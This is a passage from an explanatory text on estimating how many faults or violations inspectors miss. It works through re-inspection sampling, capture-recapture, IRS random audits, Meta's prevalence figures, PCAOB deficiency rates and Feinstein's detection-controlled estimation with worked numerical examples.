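Instead of planting faults, an organisation can look for real ones that its checkers missed. It can recheck some of the cleared items, compare two detectors, run an old detector on new records, or audit a random sample of everything. This avoids having to make planted faults realistic, but the second check also makes errors.

### Re-inspecting a random sample

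Suppose inspectors find 60 faults in a month and clear 100,000 items. A more careful inspector then re-checks 3,000 of the cleared items, chosen at random, and finds three faults. That is one in 1,000, so the inspectors probably missed about 100. The estimated true count is 160, and their sensitivity is 60 / 160, or about 38%.

Three finds give a very imprecise estimate. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77. Multiplying by 100,000 / 3,000 gives 21 to 292 missed faults, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 17% to 74%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the number of misses had doubled, the organisation would need to find about 25 misses in the first period's sample. At one miss per 1,000 cleared items, that means re-checking about 25,000 items in each period.

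The second inspector also makes mistakes. If she finds only 80% of the faults in front of her, the three she found imply 125 misses instead of 100. If she wrongly flags one sound item in 1,000, she will report about three faults even when the first inspectors missed nothing, so someone has to confirm each miss she reports.

The second inspector should not know that the items have already passed inspection, because she may then expect to find nothing. Faults are also very rare among cleared items, so the low-prevalence effect may make her miss more of them. Mixing in some items that the first inspectors flagged helps with both problems. It also shows how many of the confirmed faults among those items she finds, although these may be easier to find than the ones the first inspectors missed.

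### Sampling where the detector was unsure

Many automated detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. If the scores are any good, cleared items just below the threshold are more likely to be faulty than other cleared items, so weighting re-checks toward them will find more missed faults for the same effort.

Suppose the organisation can afford 10,000 re-checks. If a simple random sample turns up 10 misses, the estimate is 100, with a 95% interval of 48 to 184. Now suppose the detector was unsure about 10,000 of the cleared items and confident about the other 90,000. The organisation re-checks 5,000 from each group and finds 45 misses among the unsure items and none among the confident ones. It has to weight each result by the size of the group divided by the number re-checked:

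estimated misses = 45 × 10,000 / 5,000 + 0 × 90,000 / 5,000 = 90

A conservative 95% interval is about 66 to 156, a third narrower. Without the weights, 45 misses in 10,000 re-checks would have given an estimate of 450 in total.

The confident group still needs a large sample, because any fault that the detector cannot recognise will be in that group. If only 3,000 re-checks were split evenly and the 1,500 confident items contained no faults, the result would, by the rule of three, be compatible with as many as 180 misses among the 90,000. The upper end of the interval would then be almost as high as with a simple random sample.

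Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses this kind of sampling to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site draws a daily sample that favours items with many views and a high risk score. A language model labels the sampled items, and the calculation divides each result by the item's probability of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, it made the interval around the estimate about 46% narrower. Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval, because a few items with very large weights then dominated the estimate.

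The researchers also simulated a risk score that became worse at separating violations from other content. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the right answer on average, but the interval became up to 63% wider. A weaker score therefore makes this method less precise without creating a false trend.

Errors by the language model that labels the sample are more serious. If 0.1% of views show a violation and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest sends a random subset of each sample to human reviewers to track these errors.

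### Comparing two detectors

If two detectors independently check the same items, you can estimate how many faults both missed from the overlap between their finds. This method is called *capture-recapture* and was first used to count wildlife. Mills's planted faults rely on the same idea, but here one detector's finds replace the planted faults.

Suppose the first detector finds 60 faults, the second finds 50, and 30 are in both lists. The first detector found 30 of the second's 50, so its sensitivity is about 60%, and its 60 finds imply 100 faults in total. This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

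estimated true count = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each detector and *m* is the number found by both. Together the detectors found 80 different faults, so both missed about 20.

Like Mills's formula, this one tends to give answers that are too high when the numbers are small, and it fails if there is no overlap. Chapman's version reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

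estimated true count = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 51 / 31 − 1 ≈ 99

The 95% interval is about 84 to 115. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs the numbers of faults found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. Two monthly totals are not enough. The analyst must also match reports of the same fault accurately. If the analyst misses five matches, the overlap drops to 25 and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate rises to 120.

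The narrow interval depends on the detectors missing faults independently. Suppose there are another 50 faults that neither can detect. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, although there are now 150 faults. If the same faults are hard, but not impossible, for both detectors to find, the error is smaller but in the same direction. Suppose there are 100 easy faults and 100 hard ones, and each detector finds 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones. Each finds 120 faults, and 90 are in both lists (81 easy and 9 hard). The estimate is 120 × 120 / 90 = 160, but the true count is 200.

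This error can make a false trend worse. If both detectors stop finding hard faults, each finds 90, with 81 in common, and the estimate falls to 100. Each detector's count has dropped by 25% and the estimate by 38%, although the true count has not changed. This could easily happen if the same training course or software update affected both detectors.

Detectors that specialise in different faults cause the opposite error. If one mostly finds electrical faults and the other mostly mechanical ones, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high. An organisation needs two detectors that work in different ways but can both find the whole range of faults.

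Software engineers have used the method to decide whether to inspect a document again. With more than two inspectors, an analyst can allow for differences in difficulty by looking at how many faults only one person found. In one simple version, the first-order jackknife,

estimated true count = D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

where D is the number of different faults found, f₁ is the number that only one inspector found, and *k* is the number of inspectors. If four inspectors find 80 faults, including 32 that only one of them found, the estimate is 80 + 32 × 3/4 = 104.

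*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that capture-recapture was more accurate than fitting curves to the inspection data. It describes the main problem as the need for at least four inspectors to get suitable estimates. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a systematic review that identified three estimators as the most effective in software engineering. Two of them, including a jackknife, account for some bugs being harder to find than others, and the third accounts for some inspectors being better than others. None of the three can count bugs that every inspector is certain to miss.

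### Running the old detector on new records

If an organisation keeps its records and a working copy of its old detector, it can test directly whether a change of detector lowered the count. It runs both detectors on records from both periods, covering equal amounts of activity:

| | Old records | New records |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 120 | 110 |
| New detector | 66 | 60 |

The organisation's published figures would show only the fall from 120 to 60. But the old detector finds 110 faults in the new records, so most of the fall (about 87% on a logarithmic scale) comes from the change of detector. The remaining drop, from 120 to 110, is smaller than its standard error of about 15, so there is no good evidence that faults became rarer.

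The new detector's result on the old records is a useful check on whether the split depends on the order of the comparison. In this case it does not, because the new detector finds 45% fewer faults than the old one in both periods. If it had found 80 faults in the old records instead of 66, it would have missed a larger share of the recent faults than of the old ones, perhaps because the type of fault had changed. The split would then depend on the order, and the records could account for between 13% and 42% of the fall.

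Someone also has to examine the 50 or more reports that only the old detector produced. If most are false alarms, the new detector is better. The old detector must keep its original settings, including its threshold, and the records must contain the same information as before. If a new logging system leaves out a field that the old detector uses, the detector's count will fall for that reason alone.

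Pinterest makes a similar comparison when it updates the risk score used for sampling. According to Dobi and colleagues, it calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree. It also stores the sampled items, their weights and the version of the language model that labelled them, so staff can repeat the labelling if the estimate changes unexpectedly.

However, even a fixed detector can become less sensitive over time. People who know what it catches may have changed their behaviour to avoid it, as Volkswagen did with the emissions test. The old detector would then find fewer faults in the new records even if there were just as many. Rerunning the old detector can reveal faults that the new one missed, but not how many both missed. To estimate that, the organisation has to re-inspect a sample of new records that both detectors cleared.

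### Random tax audits

Tax authorities mostly audit returns that look suspicious, so the results depend on which returns they choose. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits a random sample of individual returns through its National Research Program. This solves the problem of coverage, because the sample represents all individual returns, including those that would never have attracted an ordinary audit, but sensitivity remains a problem because auditors still miss some unreported income.

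In a study of 1976 returns, the IRS measured how much unreported income its auditors missed. The auditors worked without the forms on which employers, banks and others report payments to taxpayers. When the IRS later compared the forms with the audit results, it found that the auditors had missed $2.28 of unreported income for every $1.00 they had detected. They had therefore found only about 30% (1 / 3.28) of the unreported income that appeared on the forms.

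The IRS then began multiplying the income that auditors detected without such forms to allow for what they missed. This applied a rate measured on income with a paper trail to income that often had none. A fixed multiplier also cannot reveal a change in detection, because the estimate falls whenever auditors detect less, whether they are missing more or there is less to find.

For more recent estimates, the IRS has used a statistical model that compares auditors and estimates what the best of them would have found. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reports that this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individual under-reporting in tax years 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses by themselves, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. These figures imply that auditors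 detected 52% of the tax lost to individual under-reporting, but only about 43% of the part due to sole proprietors.

IRS officials told GAO they did not know whether the adjustment was too large or too small. If all auditors miss a certain kind of evasion, the model misses it too. If some auditors wrongly report evasion, the model may adjust the others' results to match. Re-inspection would help settle the question, but the officials said they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

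In a pilot, the IRS asked specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally conduct random audits to review the same returns, from taxpayers with incomes above $30 million, and decide which issues might need auditing. The two groups generally identified different issues, which suggests that the usual examiners share blind spots. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* supports this view, finding that random audits from 2006 to 2013 missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. If more wealthy people began to use these methods, random audits could show an improvement while evasion got worse.

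Random audits are also becoming less precise. The sample shrank from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to about 4,000 for 2021, which by itself would nearly double the margin of error. To make better use of the smaller sample, the IRS now selects 1,500 returns from across the population and another 2,500 that a model predicts are likely to need a large correction. As at Pinterest, the second group would make the overall problem look much larger than it is if analysts did not weight the results.

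The estimates arrive too late to show the effect of recent staff cuts. In fiscal year 2025, audit revenue fell by 35%, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, and enforcement and collection staffing fell by 27%, according to KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Neither figure shows whether taxpayers became more honest. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* adds that audits can take years, so part of the fall in revenue may be only a delay.

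The official projection of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, cannot show this either. The IRS projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021 by assuming that compliance was the same as in 2014 to 2016, so the projection would not reflect any change in compliance since then. In September, Bell (2026) reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the IRS had postponed its next figure.

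### Removals and prevalence at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes both the number of posts it acts on and an estimate of how much rule-breaking content users still see. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations and that it would rely more on users to report the rest. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that users could now call gay people mentally ill.

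Removals then fell sharply. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, removals of hateful content fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the 3.4 million was Facebook's lowest figure since 2018, although EMARKETER attributes it to Facebook and Instagram together. Spam removals on Facebook halved in one quarter, from 730 million to 366 million.

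Part of the fall was deliberate and arguably an improvement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that 10% to 20% of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and says the company halved mistakes in the US by the end of March. But if 10% to 20% of the 7.9 million actions against bullying were mistakes, eliminating all of them would have reduced the total by only 0.8 to 1.6 million. The total fell by 2.8 million, so there must have been another cause.

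Meta estimates what its systems miss by sampling views of content and having people label whether each post breaks the rules. It calls the share of views that show a violation *prevalence*. A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once, because the purpose is to measure what users see (Facebook, 2019). Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely and publishes a 95% range. The measure covers the parts of the two sites that account for over 90% of views, but not private messages.

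Prevalence is more useful here than the *proactive rate*, the share of removed content that a company finds before a user reports it. Facebook (2021) pointed out that a proactive rate of 97% did not show what its systems had missed.

The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. If removals had fallen because people posted fewer violations, and detection had stayed the same, prevalence should have fallen too. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in violations in March, and the rise in violent content to both more sharing and its efforts to reduce mistakes. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) attributed a further rise in violent content on Facebook to those efforts alone. So by Meta's own account, looser enforcement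 let through more violent content.

The evidence on hateful conduct is harder to interpret because the rules also changed. Meta said that prevalence had remained largely consistent, with some exceptions, and did not list hateful conduct among them. But reviewers label samples under the current rules, so posts that the new rules allow but the old ones banned no longer count as violations. If the share of violations stayed level under the narrower rules, it may well have risen under the old ones. Meta could find out by having reviewers label the same sample under both sets of rules.

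Later changes in labelling make the longer trend difficult to read as well. These are the published figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewer training and workflows |
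| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence appears to have tripled in 18 months, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the changes to reviewer training affected how reviewers labelled the samples, so at least part of the rise reflects better measurement. The two figures for late 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which also says that AI tools will help measure prevalence in future reports. The latest figure, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), may therefore reflect another change in method.

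If the new reviewers or AI tools labelled stored samples from 2024, the results would show how much of the increase came from changes in labelling. Outsiders cannot do this themselves. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found Facebook's exact method of calculating prevalence unclear, though Facebook was one of only three platforms the researchers knew to publish such a measure.

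## Audit risk, deterrence and models that estimate violation and detection together

Financial auditors plan their work with a formula that includes both the chance of a fault and the chance of missing it:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a company's accounts would contain a serious misstatement if nobody checked them. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor misses it too. *Audit risk* is the chance that all three happen, so the auditor approves accounts that are seriously wrong.

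The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, assesses the company's inherent risk and control risk, and solves for detection risk. If the acceptable audit risk is 5%, inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5, detection risk must be 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the auditor needs a sensitivity of at least 87.5%.

That figure sets the amount of testing. Suppose the accounts are seriously wrong if 3% of invoices are false, and the auditor recognises any false invoice she examines. The chance that a sample of *n* invoices contains none of them is 0.97ⁿ, which drops below 0.125 at 69 invoices. If past audits found nothing, she may lower her assessment of the company's risks and test less. The table shows what happens if the real risks are still 0.8 and 0.5, and 3% of invoices are false:

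| Assessed inherent and control risk | Detection risk allowed | Invoices tested | False invoices found, on average | Real audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.125 | 69 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.25 | 46 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 0.4, 0.25 | 0.5 | 23 | 0.7 | 20% |

In each row the auditor believes she is meeting her 5% target. By the last row she finds a third as many false invoices as before, which seems to confirm that the company was low-risk, but the real audit risk has quadrupled.

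Past results are still evidence, but their value depends on how much testing produced them. Before testing, the chance of a serious misstatement is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If an auditor tests 69 invoices and all are clean, the chance drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6), or about 8%. If she tests only 23 and all are clean, it drops to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. If she treats both results simply as "no faults found", she will trust the second far too much. She can limit this error by testing a fixed number of randomly chosen invoices every year, whatever she found the year before.

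### The audit regulator's falling deficiency rates

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, inspects some of each large firm's audits every year. Its most widely used statistic is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

For the Big Four firms together, this rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It stayed at 26% in 2023 and then fell sharply. The firm-by-firm figures come from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

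| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Big Four | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
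| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The number of audits reviewed did not fall, so a simple loss of coverage cannot explain the change. Chance is also a poor explanation for the Big Four's fall in 2025, which is nearly four times its standard error.

PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) attributed the larger firms' 2024 results to more in-person work, more training for junior staff, closer supervision and stronger central support. It also credited the regulator's own efforts to push firms to improve.

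The same document allows a partial check on whether changes in audit selection explain the fall. The PCAOB picks most audits because they look risky and some at random. Across all firms, the Part I.A rate fell from 39% in 2023 to an estimated 19% in 2024 in randomly selected audits, but only from 40% to 37% in risk-selected audits. At those 2024 rates, moving five percentage points of the selections from risk-based to random would have lowered the overall rate by less than one point, but it fell by seven, from 46% to 39%. The deficiency rate also fell, from 15% to 10%, in parts of the audit that inspectors seldom review.

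However, the share of randomly selected audits with a deficiency of any kind rose from 67% to 76%, so inspectors were still finding problems. They placed a quarter of the deficient audits in Part I.A, compared with nearly three-fifths the year before. Either the problems had become less serious or the inspectors had raised their threshold for calling them serious. A higher threshold should have affected risk-selected audits as well, but the share of deficient audits placed in Part I.A fell only from 60% to 50% in that group. That favours real improvement, unless the deficiencies in random audits were milder to begin with and so more likely to fall below a new threshold.

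The 2025 results are harder to judge because the regulator changed. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Extending the earlier trend would have given a Big Four rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, about twice the published 8%. The PCAOB published no staff study of the causes this time. In 2025 it dated all four firms' reports the same day, but the dates of the 2026 reports ranged over nine weeks, with EY's last. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he calls this speculative.

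EY's forecast limits how much of the drop late removals could explain. In October 2025, four months before the PCAOB's new chair took office, the firm already expected a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). That means at most six deficient audits out of 64, and the final report listed three. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had found by then, later removals account for at most three of the 15 fewer deficient audits. But the forecast doesn't rule out that inspectors had become more lenient during 2025, before they sent the firm their findings. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports.

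The PCAOB has the records to investigate this. When inspectors believe they have found a deficiency, they send the firm a written comment form. If the number of forms per audit held steady but fewer of them led to Part I.A findings, the change happened after the inspection. If the number per audit fell, either the audits improved or the inspectors searched less. To tell which, a team could apply the 2023 standards to a random sample of audit files from both years, without knowing the original verdicts.

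Outsiders have fewer options. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors how the draft report differed from the published one, which the auditors are free to disclose. Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, are too rare to help much over one year. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* counts one restatement among the 312 audits reviewed in 2025.

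The series may soon end in its present form because the PCAOB's new board plans to inspect each firm's system of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits. Unless the board inspects some firms both ways for a year, nobody will be able to compare the new results with the old ones.

### When stronger detection lowers the count

The PCAOB's claim that its own efforts improved audits is a claim about deterrence. People commit fewer violations when they expect to be caught, so a change in detection can alter both the true number of violations and the share that gets recorded.

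If detection improves by 20% and violations fall by 30% in response, the detected count falls to 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of its old level. Stronger detection has therefore reduced the count by 16%. The count falls whenever violations drop by a larger proportion than detection rises. Economists call the percentage fall in violations for each 1% increase in detection the *elasticity* of violations with respect to detection. The count falls when this elasticity is greater than one.

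Timing can help identify deterrence, because people need time to notice that detection has changed. Suppose there are 200 violations a month and inspectors detect half of them, a sensitivity of 0.5. If sensitivity rises to 0.6, the count first rises from 100 to 120. As people notice and violations fall to 140, the count drops to 84. If sensitivity later returns to 0.5, the count first falls to 70, then climbs back to 100 as violations return to 200. A manager who cut inspection and looked only at the next month's count would think violations had fallen.

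Measuring planted-fault recall each month would prevent that mistake. The correction works whether or not detection influenced the number of violations, as long as recall and the count come from the same period.

Deterrence affects only faults that people can choose to avoid. How often engineers inspect a turbine blade doesn't affect whether it cracks, but may affect how much care the manufacturer takes.

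### Why managers cannot judge monitors by their counts

Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, model this as a manager hiring an inspector. The manager sees how many offenders the inspector catches, but not how closely the inspector monitors or how many people offend. Potential offenders, however, know their chance of being caught.

Let *p* be that chance and *T* the penalty. A person offends if the gain is greater than the expected penalty, *p* × *T*. If F(p) is the share of people who offend, the share of people caught is

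D(p) = p × F(p)

In the simplest case, the penalty is 1 and people's gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F(p) = 1 − p and D(p) = p(1 − p). For 1,000 people, this gives:

| Chance of being caught | Offenders | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The lax inspector in the first row and the strict one in the last both catch 160 people. Buechel and Muehlheusser call the people caught by the lax inspector scapegoats, because hundreds of others committed the same offence and escaped. They call those caught by the strict inspector black sheep, because few others committed it.

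Monitoring takes effort, so an inspector who cares only about pay and effort will always choose the lowest level of monitoring that produces a given count. If the manager offers a reward for exactly 160 detections, the inspector will monitor at 0.2 instead of 0.8. In this example, no payment based on detections can make him monitor above 0.5, the level that produces the most detections, so at least half the people will offend however much the manager pays.

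Raising the penalty doesn't help here either. If *T* doubles to 2, detections peak at a monitoring level of 0.25 instead of 0.5. At that peak, the expected penalty is still 0.5 and half the people still offend. The exact result depends on how gains are distributed, but weaker monitoring can offset a tougher penalty.

The answer changes if the inspector dislikes offending enough to work hard without a bonus. In that case a bonus for each detection can make him monitor less. Buechel and Muehlheusser derive the inspector's best choice as

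p = (r + b) / (2(r + c))

where *r* is the bonus per detection, *b* is how much he dislikes offending, and *c* is how costly he finds effort. Set *c* to 1 and compare two inspectors. One doesn't care about offending (*b* = 0) and the other cares a lot (*b* = 1.5):

| Inspector | Change in bonus | Monitoring | Caught per 1,000 people | Offenders per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 to 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 188 to 234 | 750 to 625 |
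| Motivated | 0 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.625 | 188 to 234 | 250 to 375 |

When the bonus rises, both inspectors catch more people, by the same amount. Offending falls by a sixth under the indifferent inspector but rises by half under the motivated one, because he has stopped deterring some of the people he is now paid to catch.

This theoretical model assumes that offenders know *p* accurately and that the inspector neither invents detections nor hides them. Its main practical lesson is that managers need a way to find out which kind of inspector they have. Buechel and Muehlheusser suggest rotating inspectors. If people take time to adjust, a new inspector initially faces as many offenders as the previous one did. A stricter newcomer will therefore catch more people at first, even if the count later settles at its old level.

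They also suggest making monitoring easier and watching how many people are caught. Both indifferent and motivated inspectors will then monitor more, but indifferent ones will catch more people and motivated ones fewer. Another option is an independent test, such as the state-wide exams that many German states use to check what school grades mean. Planting faults is the equivalent test for inspection because it measures *p* directly.

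### Estimating violation and detection together

When nobody has planted faults or re-inspected cleared cases, an analyst can try to estimate violation and detection from the inspection records alone. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed *detection-controlled estimation* to do this. He introduced it in a 1989 study of safety violations at US nuclear power plants, set out the general method in 1990, and applied it to income tax in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991).

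The method uses two equations. One gives the probability F(x) that a case contains a violation, which depends on characteristics *x* of the person or company inspected. The other gives the probability G(z) that the inspector detects the violation if there is one, which depends on characteristics *z* of the inspector or the inspection. A record shows a violation only if one occurred and the inspector detected it, so if the two are independent,

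probability of a recorded violation = F(x) × G(z)

A clean record can mean that there was no violation or that the inspector missed it:

probability of a clean record = [1 − F(x)] + F(x) × [1 − G(z)] = 1 − F(x) × G(z)

If F is 0.4 and G is 0.5, for example, 20% of cases have a recorded violation and 80% have a clean record. Honest cases make up 60% of all cases and missed violations make up 20%, so a quarter of the clean records are wrong, the same share as for the auditor who tested only 23 invoices.

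To fit the model, the analyst writes down the probability of each record and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting this set of records. A computer then searches for the effects of *x* and *z* that make the likelihood as large as possible. The basic model assumes that inspectors never report a violation that didn't happen, so someone must remove false alarms first.

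### What identifies the two parts

If all cases and inspectors were alike, the records would give only the product of F and G, which is no more useful than a raw count. To separate F from G, the analyst needs a variable that affects detection but not violation. The usual candidate is which inspector handled the case.

Suppose a manager assigns cases at random to two inspectors. Ann records a violation in 30% of her cases and Ben in 15%. Their cases are alike on average, so Ann must be twice as likely as Ben to detect a violation. If each handles half the cases, the office's overall rate is 22.5%. If Ann retires and Ben takes over her cases, the rate falls by a third, to 15%. A model that includes the inspector's identity will correctly attribute the whole drop to the change of staff.

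The comparison doesn't show what share of violations Ann detects. She may detect every violation, in which case 30% of cases contain one, or she may detect half, in which case 60% do. For the same reason, the method can't distinguish a fall in violations from a decline in both inspectors' detection rates by the same proportion. If the PCAOB's inspectors all became more lenient by the same proportion in 2025, comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

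Random assignment is essential. If Ann and Ben were equally good at detecting violations but Ann's cases contained twice as many, she would find about twice as many and the model would wrongly estimate her sensitivity as twice his. Organisations often create this problem by sending difficult or suspicious cases to their best people.

### What Feinstein found about tax returns

Feinstein used 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985, from four districts in the IRS's random audits. Because auditors often find only part of the income that a taxpayer has hidden, he estimated the share detected instead of treating detection as all or nothing. An auditor who finds $500 may have found all of $500 or half of $1,000, so the likelihood has to be summed over every hidden amount that could have produced that result.

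For each year, Feinstein estimated a separate detection rate for each of the 43 examiners who had handled at least 15 of the returns. In the raw records, some examiners reported hidden income in about 25% of their cases and others in more than 90%. After allowing for differences between taxpayers, he still found large differences between examiners, and estimated that the average examiner detected about half of all evasion.

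He estimated total evasion by multiplying detected evasion by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. He describes the margins on these multipliers, 0.42 and 0.49, as 90% confidence intervals in one place and as standard errors in another. If they are standard errors, the 90% interval for 1982 runs from about 1.25 to 2.63 instead of 1.52 to 2.36.

These multipliers implied a total tax gap of $63.4 billion for 1982 and $83.7 billion for 1987. The IRS's estimates, which relied mainly on rechecking audited returns against other records, were $62.6 billion and $84.9 billion. Feinstein took the close agreement between two different methods as a reason to trust both more.

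The agreement on the overall level is encouraging, but some of the detailed estimates are less so. Estimated detection was worse for false deductions than for hidden income, although deductions usually leave a paper trail. It was also better on more complicated returns. Feinstein suggests that examiners may try harder on such returns, or that the returns may involve more evasion, in which case the complexity variable belongs in the violation equation too.

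The estimated share of evasion that senior examiners detected also changed surprisingly, rising from 37% in 1982 to 52% in 1985, while the share for their junior colleagues fell from 50% to 34%. Feinstein attributes this to senior examiners improving relative to the others, but a change in which returns they received could have produced the same result.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

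Feinstein warns that absolute detection rates are harder to estimate than differences between examiners. Multiplying every violation probability by 1.25 and dividing every detection probability by 1.25 leaves the probability that a violation occurs and is detected unchanged in every case. Both versions fit the records equally well, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the shape of F or G.

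A small example shows how this works. Suppose two characteristics, such as owning a business and being paid in cash, each make evasion more likely. Auditors detect evasion by 10% of people with neither characteristic, 25% of people with one, and 40% of people with both. There are three common ways to model how the characteristics combine:

| Assumed shape of F | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated share who evade (neither, one, both) |
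|---|---|---|
| Each characteristic multiplies the odds of evasion (logistic) | 0.50 | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| An asymmetric curve (complementary log-log) | 0.42 | 24%, 59%, 95% |
| Each characteristic adds a fixed number of percentage points (linear) | Anything from 0.40 to 1 | From 25%, 63%, 100% down to 10%, 25%, 40% |

All three models reproduce the detected shares exactly, so no amount of data from these groups would show which is right. Total evasion is twice the detected amount under the logistic curve and about 2.4 times the detected amount under the asymmetric curve. The linear model does not give a single estimate.

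Feinstein's results are similarly sensitive. In an alternative calculation, he assumed that examiners caught every false deduction and applied a separate multiplier to hidden income. This raised the overall multiplier from 1.94 to 2.01 for 1982 and from 1.96 to 2.77 for 1985. Detected evasion per return was $1,001 in 1982 and $1,141 in 1985, without adjusting for inflation. Estimated total evasion per return therefore rose by 15% with the original multipliers and by 57% with the alternative ones. Feinstein considered the original multipliers more reliable.

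Another of his results changed direction. People who faced higher tax rates appeared to evade more when he analysed each year separately, but less when he combined the years. He also acknowledges that the model for the amount of evasion fitted badly, probably because a few people hid very large sums.

Outside evidence about a few inspectors would make the method much less dependent on such assumptions. Feinstein proposes giving a set of reference cases to exceptionally good examiners and using their results as the baseline for everyone else. Without this, the baseline is in effect the best examiners in the data, whose estimated detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90% across versions of the model.

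Planted faults could serve the same purpose. If they are as hard to find as real ones and Ann finds half of those in her cases, her sensitivity is 0.5. Ben's is then 0.25, and 60% of cases contain a violation. The organisation has to test only Ann, because the random assignment of cases already shows how Ben compares with her. Repeating her test each year would also reveal a general decline in detection that the inspection records could not show.

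## Outcome measures that do not depend on the detector

If all inspectors start missing more faults, comparing them with one another would not reveal the decline, but the product's users may notice it because more faults reach them. Users' complaints, injuries and survey answers do not come from the inspectors, so a manager can use them to check the detected count. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests in the laboratory, but measurements on the road showed that they emitted more in actual use.

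Some independent measures count escapes, meaning faults that the detector missed, and these become more common when detection weakens. Other measures, such as a survey of crime victims, cover all faults, detected or not, so they stay level if only detection changes.

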